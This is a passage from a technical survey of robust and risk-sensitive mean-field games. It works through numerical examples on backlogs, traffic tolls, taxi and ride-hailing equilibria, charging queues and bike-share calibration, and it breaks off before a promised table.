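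A robust policy can also be right even when its population forecast is far off. Langner and colleagues solve a game in which banks can pay for better risk management. If a share m of banks has sound loans, a bank that pays has sound loans next period with a probability between b + hm and b + hm + w. The parameter b is the lowest possible probability when no other bank has sound loans, h measures how much other banks' soundness helps, and w is the width of the uncertainty. Under their assumptions, all banks pay and the worst case is always the lower end of the range. With b = 0.15, h = 0.5 and w = 0.3, the equilibrium share of banks with sound loans approaches 30% over a long enough horizon. If the upper end is true, the same behaviour leads to a share near 90%. Increasing w would change neither the policy nor the forecast, because both depend only on the lower end of the range.

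### How large should the uncertainty set be?

If the law is estimated from data, players can use a confidence interval. Suppose an analyst watches 61 players who make no effort, and about 80% of them land in the crowded place. The 95% interval for θ is then roughly 0.7 to 0.9. With 6,100 players, the interval is 0.79 to 0.81. Players who plan for 0.81 make an effort of 0.371, and if θ is 0.8, each could save only 0.0004 by deviating. In a game with many states, the analyst needs an interval for every state and action. A rectangular set allows all the estimates to be wrong in the worst direction at once, which is unlikely if the estimation errors are independent.

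If there is little data, an analyst can compute the equilibrium for several radii and see where it changes. Langner and colleagues do this for a game in which players choose whether to hold an asset that is hard to trade. Holding the asset is profitable only when few others hold it, and trying to buy or sell has a cost. The two states are a distance of 1 apart, so with a W₁ radius of 1, nature can choose any probability of ending up with the asset. Players' actions then have no effect on what happens to them, so they stop paying to trade, however good the opportunity.

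The same experiment shows that the worst law's effect on buying can reverse as the set grows. In the second of two periods, the worst law makes buying more likely to succeed as the radius increases to 1/3, because most players already hold the asset by then and holding it is unprofitable. At 1/2, the next radius tested, fewer players hold the asset and holding it is profitable again, so the worst law makes buying less likely to succeed. An analyst who assumed that failing to buy was always the bad outcome would misidentify the worst law at the smaller radii.

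### Fear of what other populations will do

Players may know the law of motion but not how others will behave. *Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (Jeloka, Ganguly and Tsiotras, 2026) studies this problem for several interacting populations over a finite horizon. In its motivating example, trading algorithms share a market with human investors, who may panic or follow trends. Each population has a forecast of how the others will be distributed over time, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over a set of paths around that forecast. The paper calls this risk aversion, although players don't consider how variable the reward is.

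Each path in the set must stay within a given total variation distance of the forecast at every date. It must also be feasible, meaning that some behaviour by the other population could produce each step. In the crowding game with θ = 0.8, for example, a distance of 0.4 around a crowd of 0.508 would by itself allow a crowd of 0.9. But no behaviour can put more than 80% of players in the crowded place, so players can ignore that case.

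Jeloka and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists. With entropy regularisation and further conditions, their fixed-point map is a contraction. They also adapt fictitious play and show that its exploitability falls to zero under mild assumptions on the rewards.

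## How is model uncertainty handled in continuous time?

In continuous time, a player's state changes through random noise and a drift that the player partly controls. The simplest model error is an unknown term added to the drift. Most work on cautious players in this setting assumes that an adversary chooses the worst term for the player but is penalized according to its size.

### The two equations

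Let the state x drift at rate b(x, a), with noise of size σ. In a stationary equilibrium with discount rate r, the lowest total cost V(x) and the population density μ(x) satisfy

rV(x) = minₐ [c(x, a, μ) + b(x, a)V′(x)] + ½σ²V″(x)

0 = −(b(x, a*(x)) μ(x))′ + ½σ²μ″(x),

where a*(x) is the action that attains the minimum. The first, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, is the continuous-time version of the Bellman equation. The second, the Fokker–Planck equation, requires as many players to enter each small range of states as leave it. A discount rate of r = 0.5, for example, corresponds to β ≈ 0.61 per unit of time.

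Outside a stationary equilibrium, the value and population equations both gain a time derivative. In a game with a final date, one solves the value equation backwards from that date and the population equation forwards from the start. The population doesn't necessarily settle at a stationary solution. Tembine, Zhu and Başar (2012), in *Risk-Sensitive Mean Field Games*, warn that even a unique rest point of the population equation may be unstable.

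The following game is constructed for illustration. Let x be a firm's backlog of work, which is negative if the firm is ahead of schedule. New work arrives at rate 1, and the firm works at rate a, so b = 1 − a. The cost per unit of time is

x²/2 + mx/2 + a²/2,

where m is the average backlog of all firms. The middle term makes a backlog more expensive when other firms are behind too, perhaps because they all need the same subcontractors. With r = 0.5, the best effort is a = 0.78x + 0.74 and the average backlog is 1/3.

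### Deriving the worst disturbance

Now let nature add w to the rate at which work arrives. Nature wants the firm's cost to be high but pays w²/(2γ) per unit of time, discounted like the firm's own costs. A larger γ makes disturbances cheaper, so γ measures how little the firm trusts its model. The value equation becomes

rV = minₐ max_w [x²/2 + mx/2 + a²/2 − w²/(2γ) + (1 − a + w)V′] + ½σ²V″.

The terms that contain w are wV′ − w²/(2γ), which are largest at w = γV′. The terms that contain a are a²/2 − aV′, which are smallest at a = V′. So the worst disturbance is always γ times the firm's own effort, and it is strongest where an extra unit of backlog would cost the most. Substituting both gives

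rV = x²/2 + mx/2 + V′ − ½(1 − γ)(V′)² + ½σ²V″.

A quadratic function V = ½Px² + Sx + C solves this if

(1 − γ)P² + rP = 1 and S = P(m/2 + P).

With r = γ = 0.5, this gives P = 1 and an effort of a = x + m/2 + 1. For the population to be stationary under the worst disturbance, average effort must equal the average arrival rate, which is 1 plus half the average effort. Average effort is therefore 2, the average disturbance is 1, and m = 2/3.

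An analyst can judge whether γ = 0.5 is too cautious by asking how soon a firm would notice such a disturbance. If σ = 1, the disturbance adds about 4 units of unexpected work over four units of time, while noise alone has a standard deviation of 2. A firm with data from a much longer period could rule out a disturbance this large and should use a smaller γ.

A stationary population also requires γ to be below 1. At γ = 1, the worst disturbance cancels all of the firm's effort and the backlog grows forever. The value equation still has a solution for γ up to 1 + r²/4, or 1.0625 here, because discounting keeps the total cost finite. A finite worst-case cost therefore doesn't guarantee that a stationary equilibrium exists.

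In *Robust Mean Field Games*, Bauso, Tembine and Başar (2016) set up the pair of equations for players whose states are subject to both noise and a disturbance, and apply them to the production of an exhaustible resource. They also show that tracking a function of the population's average instead of its whole distribution makes the problem much smaller. The same reduction works in the backlog game because other firms matter only through m.

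### A disturbance that hits everyone

In the backlog game, each firm's disturbance responds to that firm's own state. *Robust Mean Field Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Games with Unknown L²-Disturbance* (Huang and Huang, 2017) studies a single disturbance that all players share, such as a change in taxes, subsidies or interest rates. Its games have a finite horizon, linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The disturbance can vary over time but can't depend on any player's private noise, because Huang and Huang consider it too pessimistic to assume that a common shock is tailored to one player's noise.

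A common disturbance also moves the population, so a player who looks for the worst one must work out its effect on everyone else. The population's movement can make the disturbance less harmful. In the numerical examples of Huang and Huang, players want to stay close to 0.8 times the population average, so a push that moves everyone by 1 changes the gap between a player and that target by only 0.2. In the backlog game, by contrast, a common push would do more damage than a private one, because it would raise m as well as x.

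Whether nature's problem has a solution depends on the horizon and on how the population moves by itself. In one example, deviations of the population average grow at rate 0.75, and the horizon must be shorter than about 2.75. Over a longer horizon, nature could gain without limit by choosing ever larger disturbances, because the damage would outweigh the penalty. In another example, deviations shrink at rate 0.25, and any finite horizon works. These conditions don't carry over directly to a stationary game, which has no final date and discounts later damage.

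Huang and Huang also show that, with finitely many players, the resulting strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium in terms of worst-case costs.

### Risk aversion and fear of the worst case

Another kind of caution involves no opponent. A risk-sensitive player minimises

(1/η) ln E[exp(ηC)]

instead of the expected value of the total cost C. For small η, this is approximately the mean of C plus η/2 times its variance, as Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2018) note in *Discrete-time Risk-sensitive Mean-field Games*. The player trusts the model but dislikes variation in cost.

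In the finite-horizon games of Tembine and colleagues, this criterion adds a term proportional to (V′)² to the value equation. The penalised disturbance in the backlog game also added such a term, ½γ(V′)². The two terms are equal if γ = ησ², so a player who fears risk can behave exactly like one who fears a wrong drift. *On the Solvability of Risk-Sensitive Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games* (Djehiche and Tembine, 2018) also uses a finite horizon. Its condition for a unique best response, ησ² < 1 in the units of the backlog game, matches the limit on γ above. For larger η, the solution can blow up before the final date.

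*Linear Quadratic Risk-Sensitive and Robust Mean Field Games* (Moon and Başar, 2017) proves that risk-sensitive and robust players use identical control laws but face different population terms, because the worst-case disturbance in the robust game also affects the population. As the players' caution goes to zero, both equilibria approach the ordinary one.

The backlog game shows the same difference with discounting. Adding ½γ(V′)² to the ordinary value equation, with γ = 0.5, again gives the rule a = x + m/2 + 1. But risk-averse firms don't expect any extra work, so their average effort must be 1, which gives m = 0.

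| Firms | Effort | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the model | 0.78x + 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Dislike risk | x + 1 | 0 |
| Plan for the worst disturbance, and it occurs | x + 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Plan for the worst disturbance, but none occurs | x + 1.33 | −0.33 |

Risk aversion lowers the predicted backlog, while fear of a disturbance raises it. An analyst who solved the risk-sensitive game in place of the worst-case game would correctly find how a firm responds to its own backlog but would get the industry forecast wrong.

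### Why risk-sensitive plans change over time

The risk-averse firms in the table are equally cautious at every date, but a player who applies the exponential criterion to the total discounted cost becomes less cautious over time, even if nothing else changes. By date t, discounting has multiplied all remaining costs by βᵗ, so the player treats them as if the risk parameter were ηβᵗ instead of η.

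In the worst-case interpretation, the exponential criterion corresponds to an undiscounted penalty on disturbances. Later disturbances do less damage in present-value terms but are penalized just as heavily, so the worst-case disturbances shrink over time. The backlog game has a stationary solution because it discounts the penalty too.

In *Risk-sensitive mean field stochastic games*, Tembine uses a discrete-time game with discounted payoffs to show that stationary strategies can be suboptimal. Here a risk-loving player chooses between two gambles. Gamble A pays 3 with probability 1/3, and gamble B pays 2 + 1/x with probability 1/2, where x is the player's state. B pays more on average, but A has the bigger prize. The player prefers A while the stakes are high, then B once discounting has made them small, because the average then matters more. If x = 10 and the stakes start at 1 and shrink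 by 10% per period, the switch comes after 22 periods.

This example has a gap. Choosing A once moves the player to a state where only A is available, so the player can never switch. The conclusion still holds if the player stays in the same state after either gamble.

The crowding game leads to the same conclusion for players who dislike risk. Suppose η = 4, β = 0.9, λ = 1 and θ = 0.8, and hold the crowd at its ordinary equilibrium value of 0.508. The best effort at date t minimises

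a²/2 + (1/ηₜ) ln[1 + θ(1 − a)(exp(ηₜβλm) − 1)], where ηₜ = ηβᵗ.

The best effort is 0.254 at first and 0.349 ten periods later, and approaches the ordinary value of 0.365. Risk aversion reduces effort here because players are more likely than not to land in the crowded place, and moderate effort makes the outcome less certain. Since the best effort against any fixed crowd changes with the date, this game has no stationary equilibrium under the exponential criterion.

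Saldi and colleagues let both the policy and the population vary over time. For discrete-time games with bounded costs and the discounted exponential criterion, they prove that such an equilibrium exists and that its policy is nearly optimal for each player when the population is large but finite. Under this criterion, costs at different dates multiply instead of adding up, so the dynamic programming step is no longer a contraction. Aydın and Saldi's robustness theorem doesn't cover these games because it concerns stationary equilibria of games with additive costs.

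### Knightian uncertainty about a natural resource

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty without known probabilities. In *Stationary Mean-Field Games of Singular Control Under Knightian Uncertainty*, Ferrari and Tzouanas study it in stationary games where players maximise their long-run average profit, without discounting. In their main example, each firm owns a stock of a natural resource that fluctuates around a long-run level. The control is "singular", meaning that a firm can extract any amount at once instead of at a limited rate.

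Nature may change the drift of the stock but incurs a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the assumed law. The worst change in the drift is −κσ²V′, where κ is the level of ambiguity and σ is the size of the noise at the current stock. This has the same form as the disturbance in the backlog game, with the sign reversed because firms maximise. The best strategy is to extract just enough to keep the stock from rising above a barrier.

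Firms affect one another through an index S of the average stock. Ferrari and Tzouanas prove that exactly one equilibrium exists for each level of ambiguity. A higher S lowers every firm's profit and never raises the barrier, so it never leads to higher stocks. Uniqueness then follows as in the crowding game. But the proof relies on the long-run average criterion at several steps, so it doesn't establish uniqueness with discounting.

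In the simulations, more ambiguity lowers both the barrier and S, and more firms end up with small stocks. Ferrari and Tzouanas explain that firms unsure of the resource's future growth extract sooner instead of letting the stock build up. They also conclude that the price falls, because they read S as the price. But the price index in the profit formula is S^(−1.6), so a drop in S from 1 to 0.9 would raise the index by 18%.

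The example illustrates the method better than it does resource economics. Profit increases with a firm's remaining stock, and extraction only adds a cost. Without ambiguity, a firm would have no reason to extract anything.

### When the discount rate is very small or very large

Results for long-run averages may also describe very patient players with discounted costs. Graber, Matter and Rosengartner (2026), in *Some Remarks on the Asymptotic Behavior of Mean Field Games of Controls*, study games without model uncertainty in which players also react to one another's actions. Under assumptions that include monotonicity, they show that solutions of their stationary discounted equations approach a solution of the long-run average game as the discount rate r tends to zero.

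Their population equation contains an extra term, r(1 − μ). One can interpret it as players leaving at rate r and newcomers, spread evenly over the state space, replacing them. The term disappears as r tends to zero, but it matters for larger r. Their theorem covers neither ambiguity nor singular control, so it doesn't connect the results of Ferrari and Tzouanas to discounted games.

Graber and colleagues study populations that change over time when the discount rate r is large. As r tends to infinity, the slope of the value function tends to zero at every date before the last, so players ignore the future and choose the action with the lowest immediate cost. If the cost of control instead falls at the right rate as r grows, players in the limit move in the direction that reduces their current cost fastest, as in models where agents follow a simple rule and don't plan.

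These limits do not describe what happens to a stationary population as r tends to infinity. In the backlog game without disturbances, that depends on the population equation. The last column of the table assumes that firms leave at rate r and that new firms with no backlog replace them.

| Discount rate r | Average backlog, same firms forever | Average backlog, with newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
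| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 0.10 |

Very impatient firms put off work until the backlog is large enough that even they find it worth reducing. With newcomers, most firms leave long before their backlog gets that large.

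## How are these games used to study congestion?

Traffic engineers were solving a kind of mean-field game half a century before it had that name. *Mean-Field-Type Games in Engineering* (2016) traces the idea to work from the 1950s on Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by switching routes. When there are so many drivers that no single one affects the traffic, a Wardrop equilibrium is a mean-field equilibrium of a game played once.

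In a constructed example, drivers choose every morning between a ring road, which always takes 50 minutes, and a bridge, which takes 20 + 40m minutes if a share m of them use it. In equilibrium the two routes are equally fast, so m = 0.75. This split is also a stationary equilibrium of the game repeated every day, for any discount factor, because today's route has no effect on tomorrow.

### Why crowding absorbs some errors

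An analyst of road traffic is most likely to get travel times wrong. Suppose roadworks add 4 minutes to the bridge and the analyst doesn't know. If nobody changed route, the bridge would take 54 minutes. But drivers switch away from the bridge until it takes 50 minutes again, which happens at m = 0.65. The analyst therefore forecasts the travel time exactly but overestimates traffic on the bridge by 10 percentage points.

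The error in travel time disappears only because the ring road never gets slower. If the ring road took 45 minutes plus 20 times its share of drivers, the equilibrium without roadworks would be the same, but 1.3 of the 4 extra minutes would remain. In both versions, crowding drives people away, as in the crowding game, so their response opposes the first effect of an error. Light and Weintraub rely on the same kind of opposing response to prove uniqueness.

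Aydın and Saldi's theorem doesn't apply to this game, because a driver's expected travel time is linear in the probability of taking the bridge and so isn't strongly convex. The share of drivers who take the bridge still changes continuously with the travel times, as it does in the all-or-nothing crowding game with players who dislike crowds.

Realistic road models follow cars through a network and usually have a finite horizon. In a traffic example from *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026), a car's state is the road segment it is on and the number of steps before it can leave. Drivers choose where to go next, and a segment takes longer to cross when it carries more cars. The cost is the arrival time. The model has 17 routing decisions, a quarter of a time unit apart, and a car that never arrives has a cost of 4.25, however far it still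 has to go.

In *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion*, Cabannes and colleagues (2021) simulated more than 14,000 vehicles over 100 time steps on Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 76 links. On two smaller networks, they found that the mean-field approximation was generally very accurate once there were more than a few dozen vehicles. This result shows how accuracy depends on the number of players, but it can't reveal an error in the travel-time functions, because the finite game and its approximation used the same ones.

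The model also reproduces spill-back, in which a queue fills one road and blocks the road behind it. Spill-back weakens the damping because drivers who avoid the full road may still get stuck behind drivers heading for it.

### When the response comes too late

Damping also requires drivers to respond to current conditions. Suppose that for every minute the bridge was slower than the ring road, 2% of all drivers switch to the ring road the next day, and that they switch back at the same rate when the bridge was faster. If the share of drivers on the bridge is 5 percentage points too high, the bridge is 2 minutes slower than the ring road, so the excess falls by 4 points the next day.

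If drivers instead respond to travel times that are one day older, the share overshoots and swings around 0.75, and the swings shrink by about 11% a day. If the times are two days older, the swings grow by about 8% a day. The equilibrium is the same in all three cases, and a small model error would move it by the same small amount, but in the last case the traffic never settles there.

The same problem arises in other kinds of congestion. *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity* (2026) studies instability when commuters choose what time to leave home. *Load balancing in parallel infinite-server queues with action delay via phase representation* (2026) examines routing decisions that take effect after a delay, and draws on earlier research on queues that oscillate because customers see outdated information.

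### Tolls from a wrong model

In the bridge example, drivers ignore the delay they cause to others. Each additional driver slows everyone on the bridge slightly, adding 40m minutes of delay in total. A toll equal to the value of this delay makes drivers take it into account. The average travel time is lowest at m = 0.375, so the right toll is worth 15 minutes of a driver's time. This toll reduces the average from 50 minutes to 44.4. Drivers on the bridge spend 35 minutes travelling and pay a toll worth another 15, so they are no better off than before unless they get the revenue back.

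To set this toll, a planner needs a model of both the roads and the drivers. The table shows what happens when one part of the model is wrong.

| Planner's model | Toll as drivers feel it (minutes) | Share on bridge | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 0 | 75% | 50.0 |
| Correct | 15 | 37.5% | 44.4 |
| Wrong about how fast the bridge slows down | 15 | 37.5% | 44.4 |
| Ring road assumed to take 60 minutes | 20 | 25% | 45.0 |
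| Value of time assumed to be half its true level | 7.5 | 56% | 45.8 |
| Value of time assumed to be twice its true level | 30 | 0% | 50.0 |

The third row looks surprising because the right toll does not change when the bridge slows down faster than the planner thinks. Each driver then causes more delay, but fewer drivers should use the bridge. With linear congestion and a fixed alternative, these two effects cancel, and the right toll is always half the difference in travel time between the ring road and an empty bridge.

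Errors about drivers are more dangerous here. A toll that is off by e minutes raises the average travel time by e²/40, so small errors do little harm but large ones do much more. Suppose the planner thinks drivers value a minute at 50 cents and charges $7.50. If they value it at only 25 cents, the toll is equivalent to 30 minutes of travel for them, so nobody uses the bridge and the toll achieves nothing. A planner who instead underestimates the value of time by a factor of two keeps three quarters of the gain from the correct toll.

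A correct toll also reduces the harm from drivers' own mistakes. If everyone thinks the bridge is 2 minutes faster than it is, the average travel time rises by 1.6 minutes without the toll and by only 0.1 minutes with it.

Planners can be wrong about motives as well. Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, note that selfish players in these games overuse a shared resource such as a fishery, whereas field studies often find that communities restrain themselves. In one of their finite-horizon models, each player puts some weight on the common good. If drivers already counted half the delay they cause, half of them would use the bridge without a toll, and the average trip would take 45 minutes. The 15-minute toll would reduce the share to a quarter but leave the average at 45 minutes, because there would be too few drivers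 on the bridge instead of too many.

### Taxi drivers in Manhattan

*Mean Field Equilibria for Competitive Exploration in Resource Sharing Settings* (Yang, Iyer and Frazier, 2017) studies a game much closer to the stationary discounted games of Aydın and Saldi. A player, such as a taxi driver, sees the demand level z and the number of players n at the current location. At random times, the player earns F(z, n) and then stays or moves to a random new location. After each payment, the player leaves the game for good with probability 1 − γ, so the survival probability γ acts as a discount factor.

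The rest of the population affects each player through two numbers, the rate at which players arrive at a location and the expected value of moving elsewhere. In equilibrium, both must match what the players' behaviour produces. Yang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, and that if F falls as n rises, there is one in which players leave a location when the number of players there exceeds a threshold that depends on demand. With two levels of demand, finding such an equilibrium mostly means finding two thresholds.

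An error about how long high demand lasts can matter even if the analyst knows exactly how often it occurs. In the numerical experiments, half of all locations offer earnings at any time, and each player at one of them earns 1/n^α, where n is the number of players there. When conditions change slowly, players gather at these locations. If α = 0.5, a location's total earnings grow with the number of players, so gathering helps and faster changes reduce welfare. If α = 1.5, total earnings shrink as more players arrive, so faster changes increase welfare. A static model would give the same result for every speed of change.

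In a case study of Manhattan, Yang and colleagues set some parameters from data and others by judgment. They divide the island into 12 regions with 400 drivers each, and each driver reconsiders about once a day, with a planning horizon of 200 days. Payments come from yellow cab records. They use rain as a proxy for high demand and weather records to set how often it starts and stops. They model total fares at a location as f(z)√n and assume that f is 20% higher when demand is high.

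They then ask what happens if a ride-hailing platform raises its commission, which works like a toll on earnings.

| Commission, normal demand | Commission, high demand | Drivers' revenue | Platform's revenue | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 17.5% | −2.94% | +16.66% | 0.00% |
| 15% | 20% | −2.36% | +13.20% | −0.02% |
| 20% | 15% | −3.49% | +19.46% | −0.04% |
| 20% | 20% | −5.88% | +33.32% | 0.00% |

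All changes are relative to a 15% commission in both states. The first and last rows can be calculated without solving the game, because a uniform commission multiplies every payment by the same factor and gives drivers no reason to move differently. The ratio 0.825/0.85 is 2.94% below 1. In the other two rows, total revenue barely changes, partly because of the square root. If drivers could move freely, they would spread out until f(z)/√n was the same everywhere, and this distribution also maximises total fares. A commission that moves drivers away from it can only reduce the total, and a small move reduces it very little.

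The dollar amounts in the study are less reliable than the percentages. Total revenue is about $3.07 million an hour for 4,800 drivers, or $640 each. The data gave about $12,000 an hour per location, or a plausible $30 per driver. Yang and colleagues seem to have used the $12,000 as f(0), which the model multiplies by √400 = 20. The error doesn't affect the percentages, because behaviour depends only on the ratio of f(1) to f(0).

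That ratio is the number most likely to be wrong, because the 20% is an assumption. Using rain is also a problem, because it usually reaches all of Manhattan at once, while the model assumes that demand varies independently across regions, so that a driver can hope to find better business elsewhere.

The conditions for robustness hold only in part, because drivers have just two options and so strong convexity fails. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the equilibrium is unique when there are two levels of demand and F falls with n, and their numerical searches support this. If they are right, small errors in f should move the equilibrium only a little, by the same kind of argument as before. Yang and colleagues did not compare the predicted movements of drivers with real ones.

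### A wild goose chase

*Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis, 2025) studies drivers who finish a trip in one region and either look for a customer there or drive empty to another. Each driver maximises long-run average earnings, without discounting. Drivers affect one another through the time a job takes, which depends on how many drivers become available in a region per minute. If this time always rises with the supply of drivers, the stationary equilibrium is unique. More drivers make each driver's wait for a customer longer, which should dampen errors, but they also affect how far a driver must travel to the customer, which can have the opposite effect.

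It need not rise when the platform simply matches the nearest driver and customer at any distance. Take a single region with 2 customers per minute per square kilometre, cars that travel at 30 km/h, 10-minute trips, and customers who give up after a minute on average. If w cars per square kilometre are idle, the average pick-up takes 1/√w minutes. Serving every customer therefore requires

w + 2/√w + 20

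cars per square kilometre: those that are idle, those on the way to a customer and those on a trip. This sum is never below 23. (Li and colleagues print a factor of 1/3 in the general formula for this minimum, where their own equation gives 3.)

With 23.1 cars per square kilometre, there are three equilibria. In the best one, the platform serves everyone and pick-ups take about 50 seconds. In the worst, which economists call a wild goose chase, no cars are idle, each car that becomes free goes to a distant customer, pick-ups take two and a half minutes, and 8% of customers give up. If the model assumes that trips average 10 minutes but they really average 10.1, serving everyone would need at least 23.2 cars per square kilometre, so only the worst equilibrium is left. A forecast of 100% service would then be 8 percentage points too high because of a six-second error in the average trip.

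Drivers have no decisions to make in a single region, so the pick-up times alone cause this jump. With several regions, the number of possible equilibria multiplies.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose refusing matches beyond a certain distance and adjusting that distance to the supply of drivers. They prove that with the best adjustment, the time per job always rises with supply, which makes the equilibrium unique. In a simulated day with 200 drivers, this rule served 87.0% of customers, while fixed limits served between 59.1% (at 0.5 km) and 86.8% (at 3 km). The difference between the rule and the best fixed limit could be due to chance, but the rule doesn't require the platform to know the best limit in advance. It uses an estimate of driver supply from the previous hour, so it partly corrects itself when supply changes.

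The simulation doesn't test whether the rule eliminates bad equilibria, because there was only one equilibrium even without the rule. By the formula above, its 200 drivers were too few for an equilibrium in which everyone gets a ride.

### Shared servers and chargers

Hard capacity limits can turn a small error into a large one even if the equilibrium is unique. *Computational Sprinting*, by Zahedi, Fan and colleagues, studies processors that can briefly run faster, or "sprint", by using more power. Each processor is either ready to sprint, cooling down, or waiting for power to recover. A ready processor chooses whether to sprint, and the benefit depends on what its program is doing. The processors share a power supply, and if too many sprint at once, the circuit breaker trips and all of them must wait.

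In equilibrium, processors save their sprints for when sprinting is most useful. Zahedi and colleagues report 4 to 6 times the throughput of greedy rules, and performance within 90% of the global optimum. The main concern is an error in how often programs are assumed to benefit from sprinting. This error has little effect while the number of sprinters is well below the breaker's limit, but close to the limit it determines whether the whole rack stops.

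*A Resource Allocation Game and its Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) shows that a very large population can turn a gradual limit on a resource into a sharp cut-off. With few players, the chance that a request succeeds falls gradually as the request gets larger. As the number of players grows, the randomness averages out, until requests below the cut-off always succeed and the rest always fail. A player who slightly overestimates the cut-off and requests as much as they think they can get then receives nothing. This jump in payoffs violates the continuity that the robustness theorems require.

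Electric-vehicle charging has a softer limit, because drivers can queue. In an example from *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026), a driver's state is a position on a line from 0 to 10 and an energy need of up to 50 kWh. Drivers arrive at random and choose between stations at positions 3 and 7, each with two charging points. Each driver chooses once, so there is no discounting. Drivers affect each other through the queues, which depend on how many drivers there are and how much energy they need. A driver who needs 50 kWh delays others more than one who needs 5, even if both mind waiting equally. This asymmetry means the game has no potential, so an analyst can't find its equilibria by minimising a single function.

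Misestimating arrival rates is the main risk here. Suppose charging times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 minutes. At a station with two charging points that are busy 90% of the time, the average wait is about 2.1 hours. At 95% it is about 4.6 hours, so if arrivals are underestimated by about 5%, the actual wait is more than twice the predicted one. If only one station is busier than expected, some drivers go to the other, which reduces the effect of the error. If total demand is higher than expected, both queues grow and switching stations doesn't help. If demand exceeds total capacity, the queues grow forever and no stationary equilibrium exists, unless some drivers give up.

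Other charging models deal with when vehicles charge. *EV Charging in Smart Grids* (2025) studies a large number of vehicles over a finite horizon and proves that the condition linking individual charging to total charging has exactly one solution. This rules out jumps between equilibria within that model, but a grid operator can't use it to determine how much an error in demand matters.

### A test on New York's bicycles

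Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, some with parameters estimated from data, and none comes from a deployed system. A simulation can use real data without testing the equilibrium. For example, *Enhanced Mean Field Game for Interactive Decision-Making with Varied Stylish Multi-Vehicles* (2025) simulates lane changes in surrounding traffic taken from recorded car trajectories on Interstate 80 in California.

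*Neural Parameter Calibration for Finite-State Mean Field Games* (Thöni, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real test. It uses trip records from Citi Bike, New York's bike-sharing system. Five stations in Midtown Manhattan are states of the game, and a sixth state covers everywhere else. The game runs from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m., so it has a finite horizon. Players choose the rates at which they move between states. Their cost is b times the squared deviation from a habitual rate, plus a congestion term that rises with the crowd at the destination. They also have preferences about where to end the day. The squared term makes the cost strongly convex, unlike the costs in the route-choice and taxi games.

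Thöni and colleagues fitted the game to weekday data and compared it with a model in which people follow habitual rates and don't plan. The table shows the prediction errors (multiplied by 1,000) on weekdays and weekends not used to fit the models.

| Habitual rates | Model | Weekdays | Weekends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | No planning | 1.32 | 3.09 |
| Constant | Game | 0.77 | 3.14 |
| Linear in time | No planning | 0.83 | 3.07 |
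| Linear in time | Game | 0.73 | 3.18 |
| Linear in time | Game with flexible costs | 0.67 | 3.19 |

On weekdays, the game reduces the error by 42% with constant rates, but by only 12% when the rates can change over the day. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the game's extra parameters rather than from planning.

All the models wrongly predicted commuter peaks on the weekends. On a rainy Saturday people hardly cycled, and on a sunny Sunday they rode for pleasure throughout the day. The games' errors were more than four times as large as on weekdays, and the version that fit weekdays best did worst by a small margin. The models without planning had slightly smaller errors, but Thöni and colleagues caution that this doesn't make them better models of weekends. Strong convexity could not have prevented these errors, because it limits the effect of small errors in the model, and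 leisure trips differ from commutes in timing, destination and purpose.

Unlike a model with habitual rates, the game can predict how people respond to an announced closure before it begins. Thöni and colleagues simulated one such closure, of a single station from 14:45 to 17:30. If people don't plan ahead, nothing changes until the station closes. In the game, they start avoiding it earlier, and it gradually empties before 14:45. There was no real closure to compare the simulation with, but records from the hours before one would show which prediction is closer.

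## How are these games used to study prices and competition?

A firm that expands takes customers from its rivals or lowers the price they all receive. The table describes five models in which players affect one another through a price or another market total. All have an infinite horizon with discounting. In the auction and reputation models, the discount factor comes from the chance that a player leaves the market.

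| Market | State | Choice | Payoff each period | What links the players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality competition | Product quality | Investment in quality | Revenue minus investment | Average attractiveness of all products |
| Capacity competition | Production capacity | Investment in capacity | Price times capacity, minus investment | Price at which buyers take all output |
| Repeated auctions | Belief about the item's value | Bid | Value minus price, if the bid wins | Distribution of rivals' bids |
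| Online reputation | Average rating and number of reviews | Effort to earn good reviews | Revenue minus cost of effort | Average standing of all sellers |
| Household saving | Savings and labour productivity | Next period's savings | Utility from consumption | Interest rate and wage at which firms use all savings as capital |

### A quality ladder with two rungs

In the quality-ladder model of Adlakha and colleagues, a firm with quality x has attractiveness (x + 1)^θ, where θ measures how much customers care about quality. Its revenue is proportional to its attractiveness divided by the industry average. Investing an amount a raises quality by one level with probability αa/(1 + αa). In the same period, quality can also fall by one level, with probability δ.

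Quality has no upper limit in the original model, but a constructed version with two quality levels is easy to solve. Let quality be 0 or 3 and let θ = 0.5, so attractiveness is 1 at the lower level and 2 at the higher level. Average revenue is 1, a unit of investment costs 0.1, α = 1, β = 0.9 and δ = 0.3.

If a share m of firms is at the top, a top firm earns 1/(1 + m) more per period than a bottom firm. Let D be the total discounted advantage of starting at the top. A successful investment helps a bottom firm only if its product doesn't depreciate in the same period, and helps a top firm only if it does. Setting the cost of a little more investment equal to the expected gain gives

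(1 + a_bottom)² = 9(1 − δ)D and (1 + a_top)² = 9δD,

where D solves

(1 − 0.9δ)D = 1/(1 + m) + 0.6(√(1 − δ) − √δ)√D.

For the industry to be stationary, as many firms must fall as climb:

mδ/(1 + a_top) = (1 − m)(1 − δ)a_bottom/(1 + a_bottom).

The investment rule therefore depends on m through D, and m depends on the investment rule through the last equation. If firms expect more rivals at the top, the top is worth less to them, so they invest less and fewer reach it. This feedback is weak here, so competition offsets little of a model error. Raising the expected share of firms at the top by 10 percentage points lowers the resulting share by only about 0.9 points.

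The table shows what happens when the assumed model has one parameter wrong. The last two columns give the outcome if firms follow the resulting rule in the true model.

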